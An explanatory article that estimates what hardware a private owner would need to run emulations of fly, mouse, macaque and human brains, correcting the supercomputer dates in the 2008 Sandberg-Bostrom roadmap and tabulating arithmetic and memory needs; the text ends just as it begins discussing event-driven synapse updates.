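# What it would cost an individual to run animal and human brain emulations

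## What is a brain emulation, and which of its costs would a private owner pay?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a brain closely enough to behave as that brain does, and for the same reasons. It may model a particular brain or one typical of its species. Neuroscientists want emulations mainly for experiments that are impossible on living tissue. In a 2008 technical roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom sorted possible models into eleven levels of detail.

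As of late 2026, a rough model of a fruit fly's brain runs on a laptop, but nobody has emulated the brain of a mouse, a monkey or a human. Any date for a privately owned mouse or human emulation is therefore the year when an individual could afford the hardware, assuming someone had already made the emulation and copies of the file were circulating.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field, follows Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing "emulation" from "simulation", which many people use as synonyms. In the report's terms, a simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but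 if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the diarist's brain. An emulation of that brain would either contain the memory itself or lack it.

Most brain models fall between these extremes, with neurons that fire realistically but wiring that their makers guessed. It is simplest to call these simulations too. How good a model must be to count as an emulation is partly subjective. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) requires a verified wiring diagram of all neurons, several cell types including non-neural ones, connections that grow and shrink, interacting chemical signalling systems, and a virtual body. No existing model meets that standard, even for a worm.

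### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Brains compute mainly with neurons, cells that keep a small voltage across their outer membrane. If this voltage climbs past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels along a thin fibre (the axon) to synapses, the points where the neuron meets other cells. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical that raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. Energy budgets for the rodent cortex are based on about four spikes per neuron per second.

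Synapse strengths change with use, and most neuroscientists think the lasting changes are the physical basis of memory. A model with frozen weights keeps these strengths fixed, so it can react to its surroundings but cannot form lasting memories.

The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. Its size largely determines how much computing an emulation needs, and the table gives the numbers for five animals. Most of the numbers come from Zanichelli and colleagues, but the macaque's neuron count comes from *Cellular Scaling Rules for Primate Brains*, by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2007).

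| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | about 5,000 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Fruit fly (brain only) | 130,000–140,000 | over 50 million | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Mouse | 63–70 million | 0.2–2 trillion | Neurons: Zanichelli and colleagues; synapses: calculated from their densities |
| Rhesus macaque | about 6.4 billion | 7–74 trillion | Neurons: Herculano-Houzel and colleagues; synapses: scaled from the human ratio |
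| Human | 86 billion | 100–1,000 trillion | Zanichelli and colleagues |

The neuron counts are fairly reliable, though the fly's rises to about 166,000 if one includes the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Synapse counts are much less certain, especially the mouse's, for which two reasonable methods give estimates that differ by as much as almost tenfold. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, holds about 523 million synapses. At that density, the whole brain, which is 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, would have 220 to 240 billion. The other method multiplies the mouse's 70 million neurons by the 8,000 to 30,000 synapses that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a single mammalian neuron, which yields 0.6 to 2.1 trillion. That is probably too high, because about 52 million of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and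 most of those are tiny cells with only a handful of inputs each.

The human range is also tenfold, but a count for the neocortex alone gives 164 trillion synapses, plus or minus 17 percent. If that is right, the bottom of the range is too low. Nobody has counted the synapses across a whole macaque brain, so the macaque figure assumes that a monkey's neurons have as many on average as a human's. Scaling from the mouse would be worse, since electron microscopy of small samples suggests that macaque cortical neurons receive two to five times fewer synapses than mouse ones.

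### What the machine has to do

To run a model of this sort, a computer stores a few numbers for every neuron and every synapse. It typically updates them once per tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, or 10,000 times per simulated second. Whether a given machine can run the model depends on four quantities.

The most familiar computing requirement is arithmetic speed, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. One of the simplest spiking neuron models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, tracks only the voltage, its slow leak back to rest, and the firing threshold. Each neuron needs roughly 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so a fly's 140,000 neurons need at most 6 billion FLOP/s, which a modern computer can easily handle. But synapses outnumber neurons by hundreds to one in the fly and by thousands to one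 in mammals, and they usually account for most of the arithmetic.

Memory capacity is the number of bytes the machine can hold ready for use while the emulation runs. If each of the fly's 50 million synapses needs one 32-bit number, or four bytes, the synapses take up 200 megabytes, which fits on a phone.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the machine can move between its memory and its processors. In a clock-driven program, the processor fetches all 200 megabytes in each of the 10,000 rounds, which requires 2 terabytes per second, well beyond what the main memory of an ordinary desktop computer can supply. An event-driven program processes a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate from the fly brain's oxygen consumption that its neurons can average at most about four spikes per second, so the same synapses would require less than a gigabyte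 per second. Real event-driven programs save less than this calculation implies, because they must still update the neurons regularly and keep track of a great many spikes.

Hardware needs also depend on the real-time factor, the computer time needed per second of brain time. At a factor of 1, the emulation runs in real time. The largest human-scale simulation so far ran at a factor of up to about 120, so one simulated minute took up to about two hours. An owner who accepts a higher factor can use slower processors and less bandwidth, but can reduce memory capacity much less. The processors need access to the whole emulated brain, and repeatedly fetching parts of it from disk slows the machine enormously.

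### Making, fitting and running

Discussions of what an emulation would cost often conflate the expenses of mapping the brain, fitting the model to that map, and running the fitted model.

To make the map, technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image every section under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from image to image, but it wrongly splits some neurons and merges others, so people have to find and correct the errors. This proofreading accounts for most of the cost. The first worm connectome, from 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's dollars. The cost is now around $100 per neuron for animals with fewer than a million neurons, and over $1,000 for mice, whose neurons are larger and branch more. At $1,000 per neuron, mapping a whole mouse brain would cost about $70 billion.

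A 2023 study for the Wellcome Trust arrived at a lower figure. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) gives the study's estimates as $200 to $300 million for imaging a mouse brain and another $7 to $21 billion for proofreading, with the work taking up to 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues, apparently drawing on the same study, write only that proofreading could cost more than $1 billion. The gap between the two accounts is a reason to treat the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

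*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the survey, gives two rounder figures, $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. These are budget thresholds, sums that governments or consortia might conceivably raise, rather than price forecasts. To stay under them, mapping would have to cost at most about $14 per neuron for the mouse and a little over $1 per neuron for the human.

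Schons now thinks that a mouse connectome could take five years and $100 million. He relies on three advances: swelling tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research with a reported 84-fold gain in proofreading throughput. Later in the same essay he puts the first mouse connectome at "low hundreds of millions", so $100 million is probably the bottom of his range. For a human brain he multiplies by a thousand, which gives about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each one after it. These estimates assume that machines will do nearly all the proofreading, which nobody has yet shown across a whole mammalian brain.

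The next step is to fit the model. A connectome gives the wiring, but the model also needs values for properties such as how fast each neuron recovers after a spike and how strong each synapse is. Researchers adjust these parameters until the model's activity resembles recordings from living animals. Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate what the computing for this step would cost, because it depends on the model, the data and the fitting method, and no standard benchmarks exist. Getting adequate recordings is harder than the computing. The best methods capture about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons at once, and even a model that matches such data perfectly may have the wrong parameters, since different sets may produce the same activity. For mammals, modellers will probably have to infer much of each neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, and no one knows how well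 that will work. Schons guesses that a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s would cost about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s would cost tens of billions, but adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human date 20 to 50 years later.

A private owner would pay none of this, because making and fitting a model produces a file of neurons, connections and parameter values that costs next to nothing to copy. The file is also far smaller than the images used to make it. Scanning a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres yields about an exabyte of data (a million terabytes), while running a mouse model takes one or two terabytes of memory, by the survey's estimate. The owner would pay for a machine that can hold and update the model, the electricity to run it, and some extra computing for a virtual body and surroundings.

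For the fruit fly, mapping the brain cost far more than building and running a model from the map. On 3 September 2026 Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the Janelia research campus, Google and partners. The project took ten years and 44 person-years of proofreading, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞*. Two days after publication, Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, had a model built on the map steering a fly around the video game Minecraft. The demonstration is a poor test of fidelity, but it shows how cheap the last step is once somebody else has paid for the earlier ones and released the data openly, as happened here (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*).

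The argument applies only to copies of an existing emulation. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, assembled from the data of many individuals. Someone who wanted an emulation of their own brain would need a new scan, which would cost more than any foreseeable private budget could cover.

### What exists in late 2026

The fly is the most advanced case. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of over 127,000 fly neurons, connected as they are in a real fly's brain, with only one adjustable parameter, which scales the strength of all synapses. They checked 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, mostly about feeding and grooming, and 91 percent were correct. The model's neurons do not fire until stimulated, and it leaves out most of the brain's slower chemical signalling.

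In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walks, turns and grooms its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories because its weights are frozen. The article also reports 91 percent behavioural accuracy for the embodied fly, but that figure appears to come from the 2024 tests, which involved no body.

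Worm models are older and not clearly better. OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, and the more recent BAAIWorm reproduce crawling and some simple responses, but their range of behavior is narrow and often wrong. The worm's wiring has been public for forty years, but complete recordings of its neurons at work are still missing. The best recordings cover about half the cells.

No model of a mammal's brain comes close to a full emulation. The Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, wrote in a May 2026 article that mouse models covered only certain regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the brain. Human-scale simulations have as many neurons as a human brain, but their makers estimated the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show individual cells. In the same article, the institute estimated that full emulations of a fly or a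 larval zebrafish were three to eight years away, and that a human emulation was a few decades away.

### Three private budgets

Buyers can afford different amounts, and three budgets cover most of the range. A budget of $2,000 buys a good home computer. At $20,000, emulation is a serious hobby, comparable in price to a small boat or a second car. A rich individual could afford $1 million, as could a club that pools its members' money.

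Even the largest of these is a thousandth of the threshold for a mouse connectome and a hundred-thousandth of the threshold for a human one, so private buyers who want a mammal's connectome will have to wait for someone else to produce the file. A club could one day commission its own map of a fly's brain, since Schons expects further maps of insect-sized brains to cost a few hundred thousand dollars once proofreading is automatic.

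## How did the 2008 roadmap estimate the computing needed?

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimated how much arithmetic and memory a human brain emulation would need, and the first year in which $1 million would buy that much. The roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop held in May 2007 by the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University. The $1 million threshold equals the largest of the three private budgets, so the roadmap's dates apply directly to a rich individual or a club.

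The method is simple. Sandberg and Bostrom chose a level of detail, counted the parts that a model at that level has to track, and multiplied:

*Arithmetic (FLOP/s) = parts × operations per part per time step × time steps per second*

*Memory (bytes) = parts × bytes per part*

Both formulas describe a single human brain running in real time.

### Eleven levels of detail

The list of levels adapts one that the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed at the workshop. Level 1 treats the brain as a set of high-level modules, like the parts of an ordinary computer program. Level 2 has about 100,000 brain regions and the connections between them, and level 3 follows the average activity of 100 million groups of neurons. Individual neurons and their spikes first appear at level 4, which includes the leaky integrate-and-fire model.

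Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into compartments, short pieces with their own voltages, currents and ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the membrane). Level 6 adds the concentrations of small molecules in each compartment, and level 7 adds proteins and gene activity. Level 8 adds the different states of protein complexes, and level 9 adds their locations in the cell. Level 10 simulates every molecule separately, and level 11 adds the quantum interactions within and between molecules.

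Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the FLOP/s needed only for levels 3 to 10, and their figures run from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³. An emulation needs the coarsest level that still preserves everything relevant to the brain's behaviour, and nobody knows which level that is. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still quote the roadmap's figures up to level 9, which range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, and consider the hardware requirement radically uncertain.

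In an informal poll at the workshop, participants generally favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suggested early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, although mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what distinguishes one brain from another, but that fully accounting for ion channels, protein changes and the randomness of synapses probably required level 6 or finer.

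This is weak evidence, because Sandberg and Bostrom thank only thirteen participants by name, including philosophers and an economist as well as neuroscientists. The favoured range is also wide, since level 6 needs ten million times as much arithmetic as level 4.

### Working through levels 4 and 5

At level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 100 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁵ connections. Each connection takes 10 operations per time step. They use 1,000 steps per second because experiments suggested that spike timing might matter down to about a millisecond. The product is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but their table lists 10¹⁸.

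Sandberg and Bostrom do not explain the difference. The printed figure would be right for 10¹⁴ connections, which is at the bottom of the current range for the human brain. It may therefore be more accurate than the result of the calculation it was supposed to come from. They note that a tenfold error shifts their dates by only about five years.

A more serious problem is that the calculation is clock-driven, so it includes a great deal of work on idle synapses. Yet in their chapter on neural simulation, Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for the computation needed by programs that update neurons at every step but synapses only when spikes arrive. Their example uses neurons that fire once per second. At that rate, the brain's synapses receive 10¹⁵ spikes per second, and at 10 operations per spike the total is about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of the printed figure. Updating the neurons adds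 only about a tenth to this. The reduction would be smaller if the neurons fired faster, or if the synapses had internal states that the program had to update between spikes.

The roadmap allots eight bytes of memory to each connection, four for the address of the neuron it leads to and four for its current state, for a total of 8,000 terabytes. Four bytes can distinguish only about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for 100 billion neurons, so a real program would need either a cleverer addressing scheme or an extra byte per connection.

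The level 5 model has 10¹⁵ compartments, roughly one per synapse, each with ten variables such as voltages and ion concentrations. At one byte per variable, it takes up 10,000 terabytes, hardly more than at level 4. The amount of computation increases far more. Ion channels can open in a tenth of a millisecond, so the model takes 10,000 steps per second, and each compartment requires about 1,000 operations. If that means 1,000 operations per step, the total is 10²² FLOP/s, which matches the roadmap's printed figure.

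But the table lists the 1,000 operations as per millisecond, and a millisecond contains ten steps. That unit is probably correct, because elsewhere the roadmap gives 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond for the Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the standard model of this type. If so, level 5 needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, and the printed figure is ten times too high.

The roadmap's appendix of other estimates contains a much bigger error. Its last entry is for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons, with 10⁴ compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment. This comes to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14,000 terabytes, which agrees well with level 5. But the appendix gives the total as 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, perhaps because someone multiplied by the number of neurons twice. Zanichelli and colleagues later quoted this incorrect figure as the top of the roadmap's range for storage.

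### From operations to dates

To estimate when $1 million would buy a given amount of arithmetic, Sandberg and Bostrom needed a starting price and a "decade time", the number of years it takes for the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys to grow tenfold. They made one forecast for ordinary "commodity" computers and another for supercomputers.

The roadmap's commodity forecast relies on several decades of computer prices, over which the number of instructions per second that a dollar could buy rose tenfold every 5.6 years. Floating-point speed had grown slightly more slowly, so the roadmap used a longer tenfold period of about 6.4 years. Its formula starts at 2.33 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2007, when $1 million would have bought 2.33 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Level 4 needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 430,000 times as much. That is 5.6 tenfold improvements, which take just under 36 years and give 2042, the date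 printed in the roadmap. The other commodity dates also follow from the formula.

These dates are less precise than they look. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 3.5 to 8.7 years for each tenfold increase in the underlying instruction trend, which puts level 4 anywhere from 2029 to 2062. When they fitted floating-point speed per dollar directly, they got 7.7 years per tenfold increase, which would put level 4 in 2050.

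The roadmap's supercomputer dates do not follow from its formula. The formula takes its starting price from Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos National Laboratory. Roadrunner first sustained a petaflop (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) on 26 May 2008, according to *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*, a record from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. TOP500's *June 2008*, an edition of the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists it at 1.026 petaflops. Sandberg and Bostrom put its cost at about $100 million, as does Ferguson's trade-press report *No Surprise* (2008). That works out at 10.26 million FLOP/s per dollar. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that this figure grows tenfold every 3.7 years, which they call the decade time.

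On those terms, $1 million bought 1.026 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2008. Level 4 needs about 97,500 times as much, or 4.99 tenfold increases. At 3.7 years per tenfold increase, $1 million would buy enough computing for level 4 after 18.5 years, in 2026, but the table gives 2019.

Every other date in the column is also about seven years too early. Sandberg and Bostrom probably assumed that $1 million would buy Roadrunner's whole petaflop, when it would have bought a hundredth of that. A factor of 100 is two tenfold improvements, which take 7.4 years, and subtracting that from the correct dates gives the printed ones to within a year. In their footnote to the level 3 date, 2008, they also name Roadrunner, as if $1 million would have bought the whole machine.

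Uncertainty about Roadrunner's price cannot explain the gap. *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance* (Jackson and Jackson, 2008) gives a price of around $130 million, which would make the dates about five months later. A petaflop for $1 million was not a realistic price for any other supercomputer at the time either. That is about $1 per billion FLOP/s, whereas the cheap home-built cluster that Sandberg and Bostrom mention cost $48 per billion FLOP/s. Only the most generous figures for graphics chips were lower, and Sandberg and Bostrom describe those figures as a matter of debate.

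The table gives the roadmap's figures for a human brain, with the supercomputer dates both as printed and as recalculated from the formula. All dates assume a $1 million budget. The recalculated dates are rounded down, as the printed ones appear to be.

| Level | Parts | FLOP/s | Memory (TB) | Enough memory | Enough arithmetic: commodity | Enough arithmetic: supercomputer, printed | Enough arithmetic: supercomputer, recalculated |
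| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 10¹⁵ | 50 | by 2008 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10²² | 10,000 | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6. Metabolites | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| 7. Proteins | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2034 | 2093 | 2048 | 2056 |
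| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ states | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2038 | 2100 | 2052 | 2059 |
| 9. Locations of complexes | 10²¹ states | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2043 | 2119 | 2063 | 2070 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

The correction does not change the roadmap's main conclusion. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that if electrophysiological models are enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and 2041 is still before then. But only the supercomputer trend gives a date that early, and it is the more doubtful of the two trends. Its tenfold increase every 3.7 years comes from speeds on the TOP500 list, which does not include prices. Supercomputers were getting faster partly because each new one had more processors, which presumably made it more expensive. The trend therefore overstates how quickly a fixed budget gains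 computing power. Even the recalculated date for level 4 has turned out to be too early. El Capitan is fast enough, at over 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a supercomputer at $600 million.

The faulty dates still appear without comment in *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a reference page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The page lists 2019, 2033 and 2044 for levels 4, 5 and 6.

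Sandberg's later paper, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), avoids the problem by keeping the roadmap's arithmetic requirements but fitting new price trends. Sandberg generated 100,000 random scenarios, with the level of detail centred on electrophysiology and budgets from $1 million to $1 billion. In each scenario, emulation arrived once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. The median date was 2064 when he fitted an S-shaped curve to past computer prices, which captured their faster fall since about 2000. It was 2115 with a plain exponential, which follows the slower long-term trend. Changing the curve alone therefore moved the median by about half a century, far more than the error in the 2008 table did.

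### Scaling down to animals

For other mammals, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the computing required is proportional to the number of synapses. A mouse brain has 0.1 percent as many synapses as a human brain, so it would need a thousandth of the computing. Computers would need three fewer tenfold improvements to reach that level, which they would do 19 years earlier on the commodity trend and 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend. The table applies their figures for each mammal's share of the human synapse count to the printed level 4 requirements.

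| Animal | Share of human synapses | FLOP/s at level 4 | Memory at level 4 (TB) | Years earlier, commodity | Years earlier, supercomputer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macaque | 14% | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1,120 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Cat | 3% | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 240 | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| Rat | 0.26% | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 21 | 16 | 9.6 |
| Mouse | 0.1% | 10¹⁵ | 8 | 19 | 11 |

For a given animal, the years saved are the same at every level. On the commodity trend, the hardware for a mouse becomes affordable in 2023 at level 4, compared with 2042 for a human, and in 2049 at level 5, compared with 2068. By this method, the hardware for a macaque becomes affordable only three to five years before the hardware for a human.

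The shares are rough estimates from a 2007 paper by Johansson and Lansner about simulating the neocortex, so they may leave out the rest of the brain. A macaque has 7 percent as many neurons as a human, which is about half the share it was given. Halving that share would move the macaque dates another one or two years earlier. For the mouse, 0.1 percent of 10¹⁵ is a trillion synapses, which is within the current range.

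Sandberg and Bostrom also judged that fairly coarse honeybee emulations were feasible in 2008, 51 or 30 years ahead of human ones. These leads fit a bee with only ten synapses per neuron. A fruit fly has over 350 per neuron, and if bees are similar, the lead shrinks to about 41 or 24 years. Even then, a level 4 bee emulation would have been affordable in 2008.

### What the estimate leaves out

Neither of the roadmap's tables has a column for memory bandwidth, although Sandberg and Bostrom knew it mattered. In their trends, memory capacity per dollar improves tenfold every 4.8 years, but access times take 18.9 years to improve as much. They concluded that reading through everything in memory would take longer and longer, and that emulations might have to run on many small processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few powerful ones.

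The omission is large at level 4, where a program that reads all 8,000 terabytes a thousand times per second needs a bandwidth of 8 million terabytes per second. The roadmap's appendix includes a lower estimate by Fiala, 256,000 terabytes per second for 10¹⁴ synapses updated a hundred times per second, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not use it to set their dates.

An emulation split among many processors also has to send spikes between them. Sandberg and Bostrom identified this traffic as a major bottleneck in large simulations. Programmers can reduce the traffic by transmitting only the time and origin of each spike, or by keeping the branches of a neuron on the same processor. An emulation that had to exchange more than spikes would run more slowly than the simulations of the time suggested.

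These omissions matter because the roadmap treats arithmetic as the main obstacle. In the table, using the recalculated supercomputer dates, $1 million always buys enough memory well before it buys enough arithmetic. Sandberg left memory out of his 2014 model for the same reason. But Zanichelli and colleagues now identify memory capacity and the connections between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammalian simulations. A machine that meets the roadmap's FLOP/s requirement could therefore still run an emulation far below real time, or have too little memory to hold it.

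The $1 million also excludes electricity. In most of Sandberg's 2014 scenarios, the first human emulation uses much more power than a living brain, and in some it uses more electricity than the world produced when he was writing.

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated the computing needed to simulate a body and its surroundings, but left this out of their projected dates because it was too small to matter. A skeleton of 200 rigid bones with simulated muscles already ran on an ordinary workstation. Realistic soft muscles would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole body, and an environment convincing to all the senses would take several times that, mostly for vision. Together, the body and environment would need less than a thousandth of the computing required for a human brain at level 4.

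For a mouse brain at level 4, however, simulating the same body and environment would take nearly as much arithmetic as simulating the brain. The owner of an emulated mouse would have to use a simulation that needs less computing, such as a simple body in a world like those in existing video games. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that game software was probably adequate for testing an emulation, but that humans and perhaps other mammals might need a more convincing world for their long-term mental well-being.

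## How much arithmetic and memory do current estimates give for a fly, a mouse, a monkey and a human?

Levels 4 and 5 of the roadmap differ ten-thousandfold in the arithmetic they need. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing requirements of two more specific models, which they think bracket much of the modelling neuroscientists do today. Their simple scenario has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses that always respond the same way. Their detailed scenario, which they call only "moderately complex", has Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses whose effect varies with recent use. Both scenarios leave out slow chemical signalling, non-neural cells and the lasting synaptic changes behind memory.

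### The neuron and synapse models

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron follows a single equation for its voltage *V*:

*τ · dV/dt = V₀ − V + R · I*

Here *V₀* is the resting voltage, *I* is the current arriving from synapses, *R* is the membrane's resistance, and *τ* sets how fast the voltage settles, typically over 10 to 20 milliseconds. When *V* reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. The model takes little computation, but its neurons cannot fire in bursts or shift their thresholds, which many real neurons can do.

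Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived their model from experiments on the giant axon of the squid. It calculates the currents that produce a spike:

*C · dV/dt = I − gNa·m³h·(V − ENa) − gK·n⁴·(V − EK) − gL·(V − EL)*

The three subtracted terms are the flow of sodium, the flow of potassium and a constant leak. The values *m*, *h* and *n* lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the ion channels have opened. Each has its own equation that depends on the voltage, so the program has to track these three values as well as the voltage. The remaining letters are constants that modellers fit to the cell.

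In the detailed scenario, each of the five compartments has its own copy of the equations and exchanges current with its neighbours. Two to five compartments are often enough to capture how the cell body interacts with the dendrites, the branches that receive most of the synapses. The roadmap's level 5 has 10¹⁵ compartments for a human brain, compared with 430 billion at five per neuron, and this is the main reason level 5 needs so much more arithmetic and memory.

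Synapses in the simple scenario use an alpha function: every spike produces the same current, which rises and then fades. Those in the detailed scenario use the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which each spike uses up part of a limited pool of transmitter, which then refills. If each spike releases half of what is left, a second spike immediately after the first has half the effect, and a third has a quarter. With other settings, the released fraction grows from spike to spike, so the synapse briefly becomes stronger. The program tracks three values per synapse: the transmitter left in the pool, the fraction that the next spike will release, and the current.

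### Totals for the four brains

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repository*, released the data behind the report. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the internet forum LessWrong, quotes the detailed scenario's computing requirements as 3.45 million FLOP/s per neuron and 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse. At 10,000 time steps per second, that is 345 operations per step for each neuron and 8 for each synapse. The neuron figure is plausible because it comes to 690 operations per compartment per millisecond, and published counts for a single Hodgkin-Huxley compartment range from a few hundred to well over a thousand.

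The essay allows 16 bytes of memory per synapse, with four bytes for each of three running values and four for the address of the receiving neuron. This leaves no room for the synapse's strength. But currents that fade at the same rate can be added together, so a program can store one total current per compartment instead of one per synapse and use the freed four bytes for the strength, which makes 16 bytes just enough. Four bytes are enough for the address if the program stores each synapse on the same chip as its receiving neuron, because the address then has to distinguish only the neurons on that chip.

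The table applies these figures to all four brains, assuming that each runs in real time and updates every part at every step. It leaves out the neurons' own memory because that adds less than 2 percent.

| Brain | Neurons | Synapses | FLOP/s for neurons | FLOP/s for synapses | Total FLOP/s | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 4.0 × 10¹² | 4.5 × 10¹² | 0.8 GB |
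| Mouse | 70 million | 220 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 TB |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 13 trillion | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 210 TB |
| Human | 86 billion | 170 trillion | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2,700 TB |

Synapses account for about 98 percent of the arithmetic in the three mammals, so an error in the synapse count changes the totals by almost the same percentage. The mouse row uses the lower of the two synapse estimates. The higher one, 0.6 to 2.1 trillion, would require 5 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 10 to 34 terabytes.

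The macaque row again uses the human ratio of synapses to neurons. If a macaque instead has 14 percent as many synapses as a human, the roadmap's share, it has 24 trillion, and emulating its brain takes 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 380 terabytes. The human total of 170 trillion synapses is probably low, because it leaves only about 6 trillion for everything outside the neocortex, including a cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons.

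*State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives similar totals for the human brain, about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes. For the mouse it gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. At the arithmetic and memory per synapse used above, both mouse figures imply 60 to 120 billion synapses. That is a quarter to a half of the number a whole mouse brain would have at the same summary's density of 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre. The mouse figures in the table are therefore safer for anyone planning to buy a machine.

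The file an owner would download is slightly smaller than the running model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that about 100 bits are enough to record a synapse's connection, position, type and strength. At that rate, the file would be roughly 2,000 terabytes for a human brain, 160 terabytes for a macaque's, 2.8 terabytes for a mouse's and about 600 megabytes for a fly's.

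Zanichelli and colleagues show totals for the simple scenario only as part of the error bars on their charts, but we can estimate them roughly. Modelling a synapse with an alpha function takes two running values and about four operations per step, or 40,000 FLOP/s. A human brain then needs about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, half as much as in the detailed scenario. Neurons account for at most 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of that total. Memory hardly differs from the detailed scenario, because each synapse again needs 16 bytes for two running values, a strength and an address.

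Schons gives the same totals as the summary, but says that they are for the simplest possible neurons. This apparent contradiction may arise because the choice of neuron model makes almost no difference when a program updates every synapse at every step.

### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Clock-driven programs spend nearly all of that arithmetic on idle synapses, whose values only fade or recover exponentially. An event-driven program instead uses a formula to calculate a synapse's current values when a spike arrives.

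Among these sources, only *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives detailed calculations for this method. Its author wrote it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and describes the appendices, which contain the calculations, as mostly Claude's work. The calculations need checking step by step, and some of the steps are wrong.

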